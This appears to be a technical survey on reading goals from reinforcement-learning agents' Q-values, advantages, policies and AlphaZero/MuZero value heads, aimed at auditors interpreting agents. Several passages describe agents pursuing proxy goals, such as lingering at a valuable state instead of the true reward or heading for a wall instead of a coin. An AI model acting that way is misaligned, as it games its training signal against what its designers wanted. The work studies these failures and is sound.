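Suppose an agent in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay or move to the other room at each step, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The first reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays in B. The second gives 1 for moving into B, 0 for staying there, and −2 for leaving. The second reward is the first shaped with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 2$.

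| Action | First reward | Second reward | Q-value, first | Q-value, second | Advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| move from A to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| stay in B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| move from B to A | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Under either reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. The softmax policies are also the same at any given temperature. But while the value of A is 1 under both rewards, the value of B is 2 under the first and 0 under the second. An observer who assumed the highest-valued state was the agent's goal would choose B in the first case and A in the second, although the agent behaves the same way in both.

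Shaping can even enter a Q-function through its initial values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives plain rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, but their Q-values differ by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. So if an agent has not finished learning, the level of its Q-values in a state may be left over from their initial values, but the added potential does not affect the differences between actions.

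### What each object leaves open

Skalse and colleagues rank objects such as Q-functions and policies by how much they reveal about the reward. Each row in the table reveals at most as much as the row above it. The ranking assumes that these objects are known exactly and that the environment is fixed and known.

| Object | What it fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | the expected reward of each action in each state | how the reward depends on the next state |
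| Advantage function | how much better one action is than another | the same, and potential shaping |
| Softmax policy with known temperature | the same as the advantage function | the same as for the advantage function |
| Greedy policy that shows every best action | which actions are best | any change that keeps exactly those actions best |

The softmax policy reveals as much about the goal as the advantage function, because taking a logarithm converts the policy into the advantages. A greedy policy doesn't show how much better the chosen action is than the others, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also points out. In the two rooms, raising the first reward from 1 to 100 changes every entry in the table except the greedy policy. If the observer sees only one action per state and cannot rule out ties, even a reward of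 zero everywhere fits, since it makes every action equally good. Access to a DQN agent's Q-values can therefore reveal much more than watching the agent play.

The ranking matters little to an observer who wants to predict behaviour in a different environment, because even the Q-function may be too ambiguous for that. Suppose the agent in the two rooms has the second reward, and someone locks the door between them. While the door always opened, an exact Q-function could not show whether the reward of 1 was for trying the door or for arriving in B. Now that it is locked, an agent rewarded for trying would push at it forever, while one rewarded for arriving would gain nothing by pushing. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences change, rewards that fit the old Q-function perfectly can assign that action any expected reward in the new environment. The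 result holds only if reward can depend on the next state. If the observer has good reason to rule this out, an exact Q-function determines the reward.

### Treating value as reward

The error of taking a high-value state for a goal also has a counterpart in training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study agents that maximize a proxy reward with some value mixed in. Up to scale and an added constant, the proxy is

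$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

where $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of mixing, above 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it has only a small probability $\epsilon$ per step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on averages 0.97 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst possible result.

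Now suppose a proxy assigns a reward of 5 to the instrumental goal and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Under this proxy, staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step, while moving on yields about 1.03 per step because another long wait follows every visit to the terminal goal. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

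The theorem covers only this small environment. The paper predicts similar failures wherever an agent can seldom revisit the rewarding states but can easily linger in valuable states that give little reward, though it acknowledges that its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases. It cites an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

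Human feedback could plausibly produce the mixture of reward and value, because people who compare two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps this way, but a standard method assumes they judge only the reward already collected, the reward learned from unlimited data is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a remedy that models each choice as depending on both the reward collected and the value of the final state, and learns the two together.

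Exact advantages avoid this problem because subtracting $V_*(s)$ removes the reward for lingering in a good position. The optimal advantage is, on average, $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_*(s')] - V_*(s)$. This is potential shaping with $V_*$ as the potential, so an agent that maximizes it has the same best policies as one that maximizes the original reward. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on an approximate advantage did poorly.

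### Learned Q-values and the Bellman residual

A neural network's Q-values rarely satisfy these equations exactly. The Bellman residual measures the gap:

$$e(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

If $\hat r$ now denotes the reward that the subtraction recovers from the network, then $\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + e(s,a)$, so the residual $e(s,a)$ is the difference between the recovered reward and the environment's reward. A tester with a simulator can compute this residual for each action, averaging over many next states if the outcome is random.

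One corridor agent's Q-values did not change when the coin moved to cell 1. As this agent walks right from cell 4, its residual is zero for the first two steps and 10 for the last, which takes it onto the empty cell beside the wall. The forecast error in cell 4 therefore comes from the last step, where the recovered reward is for reaching the wall. In a real network, a large residual may only reflect inaccuracy, and learned Q-functions have characteristic errors. If large residuals kept appearing beside the wall in many different layouts, noise would be a less convincing explanation.

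A small residual does not show that the values are accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examine this for Q-functions of a fixed policy, where an average replaces the maximum. If $\Delta$ is the error in a Q-value, the residual is

$$e(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

Errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman residual. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Q-values that are 100 too high everywhere produce a residual of only 1. An average residual of 1 is therefore compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. In standard benchmarks, networks trained to minimize the residual directly had lower residuals but larger value errors than networks trained by repeatedly fitting a fixed target.

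Such a shared error can add a false reward to the one an observer infers from the Q-values. In a task with a definite end, Q-values that are 100 too high before the end would add 1 to the inferred reward for each ordinary step. An observer might conclude that the agent wants to prolong the episode. But the inferred reward for the last step is also 100 too high, and together these additions are a form of potential shaping, which does not change the choice of actions. The observer would have to include the last step to see this.

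Missing data makes a low residual even less informative. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example in which every reward is zero and the dataset contains only the step from one state to a second. If the Q-value is $C$ in the first state and $C/\gamma$ in the second, the residual on the dataset is zero for any $C$, even though the true value is zero in both states. A tester who measures residuals only on recorded training levels can therefore miss large errors that depend on states outside those levels.

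### Some reward fits almost any policy

With a policy alone, the trouble is that the fit always succeeds. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider any policy that gives every action some probability. For any function $v$ of the state whatsoever, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

makes that policy optimal in the entropy-regularized sense, with $v$ as its value function. Counting the unknowns shows why there is so much freedom. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since they sum to one in each state, and $n$ entries remain free.

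The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward of an action its own log-probability times $\alpha$. For a corridor agent that goes right 95% of the time everywhere, this means about $-0.05\alpha$ for each step right and $-3\alpha$ for each step left. This reward fits the policy perfectly but doesn't depend on the coin or the wall. A constant reward fits a policy that moves at random equally well. So a perfect fit cannot distinguish an agent with a goal from what Langosco and colleagues call a device, nor is it evidence that the network represents the fitted reward. The greedy agent's Q-values have the same weakness, because the subtraction produces some reward even from an untrained network.

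*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same family of rewards and selects one by a least-squares rule. This gives researchers a specific reward to estimate, though they supply the rule themselves rather than infer it from the agent.

Claims about language models need the same caution. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Adding the same number to all of a model's logits, the scores it turns into token probabilities, changes the implied Q-values but not the probabilities. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) accordingly splits the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model into a task reward and a shaping term. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the logits a model learns by predicting text are soft Q-functions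 from which the reward can be recovered directly. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof behind this kind of claim assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. If the writers of that text had many different goals, the formula would still return a single reward. Using log-probabilities as a training reward also creates a bias towards trivial text, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) tries to correct.

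Testing an agent in more environments can narrow the set of candidate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that optimal policies for the same reward under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. A tester can use the same idea by fitting a reward to the agent's choices in one set of levels and using it to predict the choices in another. If the wall moves to the left-hand end of the corridor, a reward for stepping right predicts that the agent will still go right, while a reward for reaching the wall predicts that it will turn round. If no single reward predicts the choices in both layouts, the agent may not have a stable goal.

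## Agents that pick the action with the highest Q-value

Under the greedy rule, an agent's choices always match its Q-values, except when it explores at random or several actions tie for the highest value.

The guarantee covers only the values that the agent compares. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two Q-functions and has the agent act on their average. If one gives 1.0 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so the agent goes right. A tester who read only the first Q-function would expect it to go left.

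A rule added after training can also break the guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to send a notification. It computes a probability of sending from two Q-values,

$$\pi(\text{send} \mid s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,\text{send}) - Q(s,\text{drop})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a controller adjusts a threshold on this probability to keep the sending rate close to that of the previous system. With Q-values of 1.3 for sending and 1.0 for dropping, the probability is 57%. If the threshold stands at 60%, the system drops the notification even though sending has the higher Q-value.

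### Order and level

The greedy rule uses only the order of the Q-values within a state. For any function $c$ of the state,

$$\arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + c(s)\big] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The level of the Q-values is a prediction of return, while their order determines the action.

This holds for a trained agent with frozen weights. During training, the overall level of the Q-values in one state affects how actions rank in the states that lead to it, because each target includes the highest Q-value of the next state. If someone adds 2 to the Q-values in cell 3 of the corridor, the target for stepping left from cell 4 becomes 0.9 × 9.29 = 8.36. This exceeds the 8.1 for stepping right, so further training could make the agent step left from cell 4 instead.

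Some networks compute level and order separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the upper part of a Q-network into a value stream $V$ and an advantage stream $A$, and combine them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. Overwriting the value stream changes every Q-value but never the greedy action, so the agent needs only the advantage stream to act. The two streams can also respond to different things. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage stream responded strongly only when a car was immediately ahead. An auditor who studied only the value stream would learn which parts of the image help to predict the score and could miss what makes the agent steer.

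### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. In cell 4 it is 8.1 − 6.56 = 1.54. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the two values would be about 9.80 and 9.61, because a two-step detour would reduce the value only slightly. The agent would still go right, but an error of about 2% in one estimate could reverse its choice.

Gaps in trained networks can be far smaller than this. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average action gap of about 0.04 in states with an average value of about 15, so the difference that decided the action was less than 0.3% of the predicted return.

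Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, show how such gaps make choices unreliable. Suppose the true gap between two actions is $\Delta$, and the estimates for the better and the worse action contain errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ that average zero. The agent takes the worse action when

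$$\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 > \Delta$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent chooses wrongly 1.7% of the time when the gap is 0.3 and 39% of the time when it is 0.04. The estimates are correct on average in both cases. When the gap is small, the agent's choice is therefore weak evidence about its goal, even though the Q-values fully determine that choice.

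### A loop in which every step has a reason

Suppose an agent can move between two states, A and B, or leave from either. Leaving ends the episode with a reward of 0.80, moving earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| State | Q-value of moving | Q-value of leaving | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | move to B |
| B | 0.92 | 0.80 | move to A |

The agent goes back and forth forever and collects nothing. The readout explains each step, since moving has the higher Q-value in both states, but it predicts a return of 0.90 from A when the actual return is zero. Moving is worth at most 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which the agent would get by leaving at the next step. Overestimates of 0.18 in A and 0.20 in the other state are enough to keep it in the loop.

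Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives a reward of about 0.07 for moving to B and 0.11 for moving back. An agent that really received these rewards would be right to keep moving. The Q-values alone don't show whether training gave the agent a goal of moving back and forth or left two estimates slightly too high.

Further learning would soon break the loop, but a deployed agent with frozen weights no longer learns. With a step size of 1, the first move from A would lower that move's Q-value to 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83, and the move back from B would lower its own Q-value to 0.75. The next time the agent reached B, it would leave the loop.

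*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar loop in a simulated bicycle ride. The agent had to balance and reach a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second and a successful ride took 50,000 steps or more, so a single step made little difference to the value. With Q-values computed on a coarse grid, the standard update at first produced policies that circled the goal forever, while a modified update that widens the action gap soon produced policies that reached it. An observer who saw only the early policies might have mistaken circling for the agent's goal.

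### Maximization bias

Q-values can be too high even when the errors in the estimates average zero. Suppose all 18 joystick actions in a state of an Atari game are worth nothing, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 18 estimates will be about 1.8 on average. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in the target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. Researchers call this maximization bias. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the bias in a simple environment and finds that it grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

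Double Q-learning reduces the bias by training two Q-functions. One selects the best next action and the other estimates its value, so an error that makes an action look best is less likely to inflate the target too. Double DQN, a widely used method from 2015, applies the idea but trains only one network. Its second estimate comes from the target network, an older copy of the trained network that tends to share its errors.

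Nagarajan and colleagues measured the remaining bias by comparing Q-values with the returns agents later achieved. Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method, which trains two Q-functions, reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher in 47.

More accurate forecasts did not always improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each Q-function its own store of past experience, overestimation on a set of 11 games moved closer to zero, but scores fell slightly. This is possible partly because the agent's choice depends only on the order of the Q-values, while the accuracy of the forecast also depends on their level. An error that raises all the Q-values in a state equally makes the forecast less accurate without changing the action, but a much smaller error in one of them may change it.

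### Targets from states and actions the agent never tried

Q-learning's target uses the network's highest Q-value in the next state, which may belong to an action that does not appear in the training data. An agent that learns by acting will often correct an overestimate, because the high value leads it to try the action. An underestimate can last much longer, because the greedy agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct it.

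An agent trained only on recorded data cannot correct either kind of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that such an agent can assign unrealistic values to actions it has never observed. The notification system learned its first policy entirely from its predecessor's logs, but its operators retrain it daily on data from its own decisions.

Missing data can also make a critic's estimates wrong. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) reports that a PPO critic overestimated the value of rarely visited parts of a four-room grid. The policy got worse in those parts and then learned to avoid them, so the agent never gathered the data needed to correct the critic.

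Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in states that the agent does visit. When an action earns a reward, the update raises its Q-value in that state and also in similar states, including the next one. The same action then tends to have the highest Q-value there too, so the next target contains the inflated value. If training replays the same step over and over, the Q-value can climb towards

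$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 for a single reward of 1 with a discount of 0.99. An auditor might read such a value as a prediction of endless reward, although the reward arrives only once.

Their remedy bars the target from using the action that has just earned a reward. It clearly helped in the game Alien but made little difference in three others, and agents sometimes did slightly better without it. The remedy can also distort the readout. If repeating the action is best, the target is computed for an agent that must switch actions after every reward, even though the deployed agent can repeat it.

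The full method also averages several networks and resets layers in which a few weights have grown too large. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience in each, its median score was 1.045 times the human level, compared with 0.917 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Its mean score was lower, at 1.799 compared with 2.247.

### Delusional bias

Q-values can be wrong even without noise or missing data. Q-learning computes each target as if the agent will take the best action in the next state. A network with limited capacity may be unable to rank the actions correctly in every state at once, so the targets can depend on a combination of choices that no single setting of its weights could produce. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this delusional bias.

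In their example, four states form a row, and the agent can advance or stop. Advancing from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent to state 4. Otherwise, stopping ends the episode, and no other step earns anything. There is no discount. The Q-function has only two adjustable weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

| State | Q-value of advancing | Q-value of stopping |
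|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
| 2 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $-\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $-\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |

The best plan is to advance all the way, which earns 2. This Q-function cannot produce that plan, because the agent advances from state 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive and from state 3 only if $\theta_1$ is negative. The best policy it can produce is to stop in state 1 and advance from state 4 after a lucky jump, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

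Q-learning doesn't find even that policy. A high Q-value for advancing from state 3 raises the target for advancing from state 2. Fitting that target pushes $\theta_1$ up, which lowers the Q-value for advancing from state 3. When the agent explores half the time, training settles at about $\theta_1 = -0.235$ and $\theta_2 = 0.279$. In state 4, stopping then has a Q-value of 0.279 and advancing 0.235, so the agent stops and earns 0 when it could have earned 2. Its average return is 0.3.

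If training instead works through the states in batches from last to first, the Q-value of advancing from state 1 can reach 2. This is the correct value of a plan that the agent cannot carry out by acting greedily.

Lu and colleagues show that for any network of fixed capacity, there is some combination of choices it cannot make, so a larger network does not remove the problem. Their result doesn't establish how often such conflicts matter in large networks. *ConQUR* (2020) develops a method to reduce delusional bias in deep Q-learning.

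### Q-values for a policy other than the deployed one

Q-learning can use data from almost any behaviour, but it always computes its targets as if the agent will act greedily from the next step on. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) describes this as estimating the outcomes of the optimal policy from another policy's data. If the deployed agent still explores, or if a controller overrides some of its choices, even perfect Q-values will not match the returns it receives, as happened with the agent beside the cliff.

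The Q-value of an action that the agent rejects predicts the return from taking that action once and then going back to greedy choices, so it can understate the loss from taking the action repeatedly. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating brings an immediate reward but may lead to a bad state. Under the optimal Q-function, abstaining is worth 0 and eating is worth $-\epsilon$, which is the value of eating one slice and then abstaining. An agent that always ate would get $-\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, a loss nearly twice as large when the discount $\gamma$ is close to 1.

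### Policy churn

The order of the Q-values can also change quickly during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared the preferred actions of deep Q-learning agents before and after single updates on 15 Atari games. One update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for Double DQN, which used only 32 recorded steps per update, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. At a rate of 10%, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action an average of a million times per state.

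It takes about one update to change the greedy action in 10% of states, but when Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners to estimate the number, the median answer was 1,000. This churn continued at about 5% of states per update after performance had levelled off, even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal.

Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations for churn. It persisted when they froze the distribution of training data and when they trained on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets. Most changes were not swaps between actions known to be equivalent. Churn fell sharply when only a linear function remained trainable, and a method that widens the gaps between action values also reduced it. They concluded that the most likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where every update can affect the estimates for every state. Many of the changes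 may be harmless, because different routes can earn the same return.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses how changes in values and policy reinforce each other. Newer agents can churn much less than those of 2022. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), Clark, Towers and colleagues added six improvements to an established deep Q-learning agent, then removed them one at a time. The table gives results on the shooting game Phoenix. Munchausen learning adds to the target a term based on the log-probability of the chosen action, and the quantile component estimates the distribution of returns.

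| Agent | Action gap | States changed by one update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| full agent | 0.282 | 3.8% | 330,000 |
| without Munchausen learning | 0.055 | 11.0% | 184,000 |
| without the quantile component | 0.180 | 0.5% | 187,000 |

Removing Munchausen learning shrank the gap and nearly tripled churn. But removing the quantile component reduced both the gap and churn, so the gap alone does not determine churn. The score fell by almost half in both cases, so low churn does not guarantee good play.

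Two training runs of the same algorithm can also reach similar scores but behave differently, as Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that choose actions at random with probabilities based on Q-values. They prove that raising the randomness in proportion to the disagreement between two runs' Q-values limits how far the two policies can differ. A greedy agent has no such limit, because an arbitrarily small disagreement can change its choice. In 18 continuous-control tasks, their method reduced the difference between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering final performance, although learning took somewhat more experience.

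An auditor's explanation of one saved copy of a network may not hold for a copy saved one update later. Comparing several copies and giving more weight to states with large action gaps would show which preferences are stable.

### From the reason for an action to a goal

Q-values show an auditor the immediate reason for a greedy agent's action, but not which expected outcome made that action's value the highest. In an example from *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020), two routes from the same state both lead to a reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes, so an auditor cannot tell from that value which route the estimate assumes.

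One solution is for the agent to learn a "belief map" during training alongside each Q-value. The map records the states and actions the agent expects to follow, and its updates match those of the Q-value. In a small environment where both start at zero, multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the Q-value. In blackjack, a map from an agent trained on a small, fixed set of games showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going bust, not because it preferred low hands. This exact equality is no longer guaranteed with neural networks, and nobody can reconstruct the map from the Q-values after training.

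Even a complete set of Q-values may not express one coherent goal. In the example by Lu and colleagues, the recovered reward in state 4 is 0.279 for stopping and 0.235 for collecting the real reward of 2. The Q-function assigns this value to stopping in state 4 only because it uses the same weight for stopping in state 1, where stopping does yield a reward. The recovered reward therefore reflects the limits of the Q-function rather than a goal that would help predict behaviour elsewhere.

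A coherent goal may still be the wrong one, as with the corridor agent that heads for the wall. An auditor needs information from outside the network to discover that the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin.

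## How search combines a policy prior with a value head

A greedy agent chooses actions using only its Q-values. An agent that searches ahead combines a value head's estimates with a policy prior, the action probabilities its network outputs before the search compares any outcomes. Changing either the estimates or the prior can change the agent's action, and their relative influence depends on how long the agent searches.

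### One AlphaZero search

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a single network takes a position $s$ and gives two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The first is a list of move probabilities, and the second estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Neither output is the move itself. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, it stores the prior $P(s,a)$, a visit count $N(s,a)$ and an average value $Q(s,a)$. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, set out what happens in each simulation:

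1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. With $N(s)$ for the number of visits to $s$ and $c$ for a constant, the score is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

2. It adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The move probabilities become the priors for the moves from there.
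3. It passes the estimate $v$ back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit and averages $v$ into its $Q$, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

The second term of the score is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior. It grows slowly as the search revisits the position and shrinks each time the search tries the move. The search therefore takes longer to first try a move with a low prior, but will return to it many times if its value turns out to be high.

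In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches, it chose the most-visited move. The values affect the choice only by influencing how often the search visits each move.

$Q$ averages the value head's estimates over many positions, so their errors partly cancel. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the search in traditional chess programs, which passes the single best value up the tree and carries the largest errors to the top. Q-learning's maximization bias also comes from taking the maximum of estimates that contain errors.

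### What each head learns from

After each game, AlphaZero adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a) \ln p(a) \;+\; \kappa \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $\pi(a)$ is the share of search visits that went to move $a$, and the last term penalizes large weights. The value head learns to predict results, and the prior learns to imitate the search.

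The value head helps train the prior, because its estimates influence the visit counts that the prior is trained to match. Replacing the value head after training cannot undo that influence. The value head also predicts the outcomes of games in which both sides search. If the prior is deployed without search, those predictions describe a different and usually stronger player, so they may be wrong even if the head learned its task perfectly.

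The policy head also gets more training information than the value head, because it learns to imitate a separate search at every position, whereas the value head learns from only one result per game. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this scarcity of results slows the value head's training. The loss does not require the two heads to favour the same move, and researchers have measured how often they disagree.

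Search also needs value estimates for positions the agent rarely or never reaches in play. Trudeau and Bowling point out that search improves a policy only if these estimates are accurate enough. Ordinary self-play starts every game from the opening position and explores mostly in the first few moves, so it covers later positions poorly. Their agents learned faster in Connect Four and in Go on a small board when some games started from previously saved positions.

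Neumann and Gros found that the value head's error in Connect Four rose as positions became rarer, although the rare positions were easier for a conventional solver. In the seed-sowing game Oware, the largest networks were more accurate than smaller ones in endgames but less accurate in openings, and they played worse. A value head can therefore have a low average error but still make large errors in the positions that matter most to the search.

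### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads, whereas MuZero learns a model to do this. One part of its network turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part gives the prior and the value for each hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues train all three parts together on sequences of five imagined steps. A hidden state does not have to correspond to a real situation, as long as it leads to accurate predictions of rewards, values and search policies.

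Since rewards can arrive at any time, MuZero's backup includes them. If a simulation ends $l$ steps ahead, the estimate it passes back to the start is

$$G = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1}\hat r_l + \gamma^l v_l$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $v_l$ the value head's estimate at the end. The value head's training target is

$$z_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

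which combines $n$ real rewards with $\nu_{t+n}$, the value that the search assigned to the state reached after them. This is bootstrapping, with $n = 10$ in Atari games. In board games the target is simply the final result, as in AlphaZero.

An auditor has to examine MuZero's reward predictions as well as its value head. Even if the value head were overwritten, the agent could still pursue any reward its model predicts within the search depth. Search also doesn't correct every error in those predictions. Suppose MuZero trained in the corridor with the coin always beside the wall, and its model learned to predict a reward for reaching the wall. If the coin were then moved, searching longer would only help the agent plan a route to the wall. AlphaZero's search scores finished games by the real rules, so a simulation that reached the wall with no coin there would return zero.

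MuZero rescales the Q-values during a search so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Adding the same amount to all of them therefore doesn't affect which action is chosen. The rescaling can also make a small difference in the raw values large relative to the exploration bonus. For example, if all the Q-values in the tree lie between 10.0 and 10.2, a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.5.

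### How the balance shifts with the number of simulations

The selection rule looks like an improvised formula, but Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it approximately solves a familiar problem. Let $k$ be the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations so far. Define each action's share of the visits, counting one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero, and a weight $\lambda$:

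$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + N(a)}{k + N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k + N}$$

The score of an action then becomes

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}$$

Visiting an action increases its share and so lowers its score relative to the others. As the search keeps choosing the highest score, the scores move closer together. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation, with a slightly simpler weight, of what happens when all the scores are equal. If their common value is $u$, rearranging gives

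$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

with $u$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is also the one that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The first sum rewards high value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the policy, so it penalizes departures from the prior. With many simulations, $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the values gain influence relative to the prior.

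Suppose the corridor agent now searches, and the coin has moved to the left-hand end, too far away for the search to reach. The prior still favours the wall, with 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "left". The value estimates favour the coin, with 0.45 for "right" and 0.55 for "left". The constant $c$ is 1. After 8 simulations, $\lambda = \sqrt{8}/10 = 0.283$, and $u$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.283 \times 0.9}{u - 0.45} + \frac{0.283 \times 0.1}{u - 0.55} = 1$$

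The solution is $u = 0.747$, which gives "left" a probability of $0.0283/0.197$, or 14.3%. The table shows the same calculation for larger budgets and for two interventions, one that swaps the two values and one that replaces the prior with equal probabilities.

| Simulations | Probability of "left" | With the values swapped | With an equal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.3% | 7.5% | 58.6% |
| 100 | 32.3% | 5.1% | 71.0% |
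| 800 | 69.8% | 2.7% | 85.4% |

Swapping the values changes the probability by 7 percentage points at 8 simulations and by 67 points at 800, while the effect of changing the prior falls from 44 points to 16. So, depending on the number of simulations, a researcher running the same test on the same network could conclude that the value head hardly matters or that it largely determines the choice.

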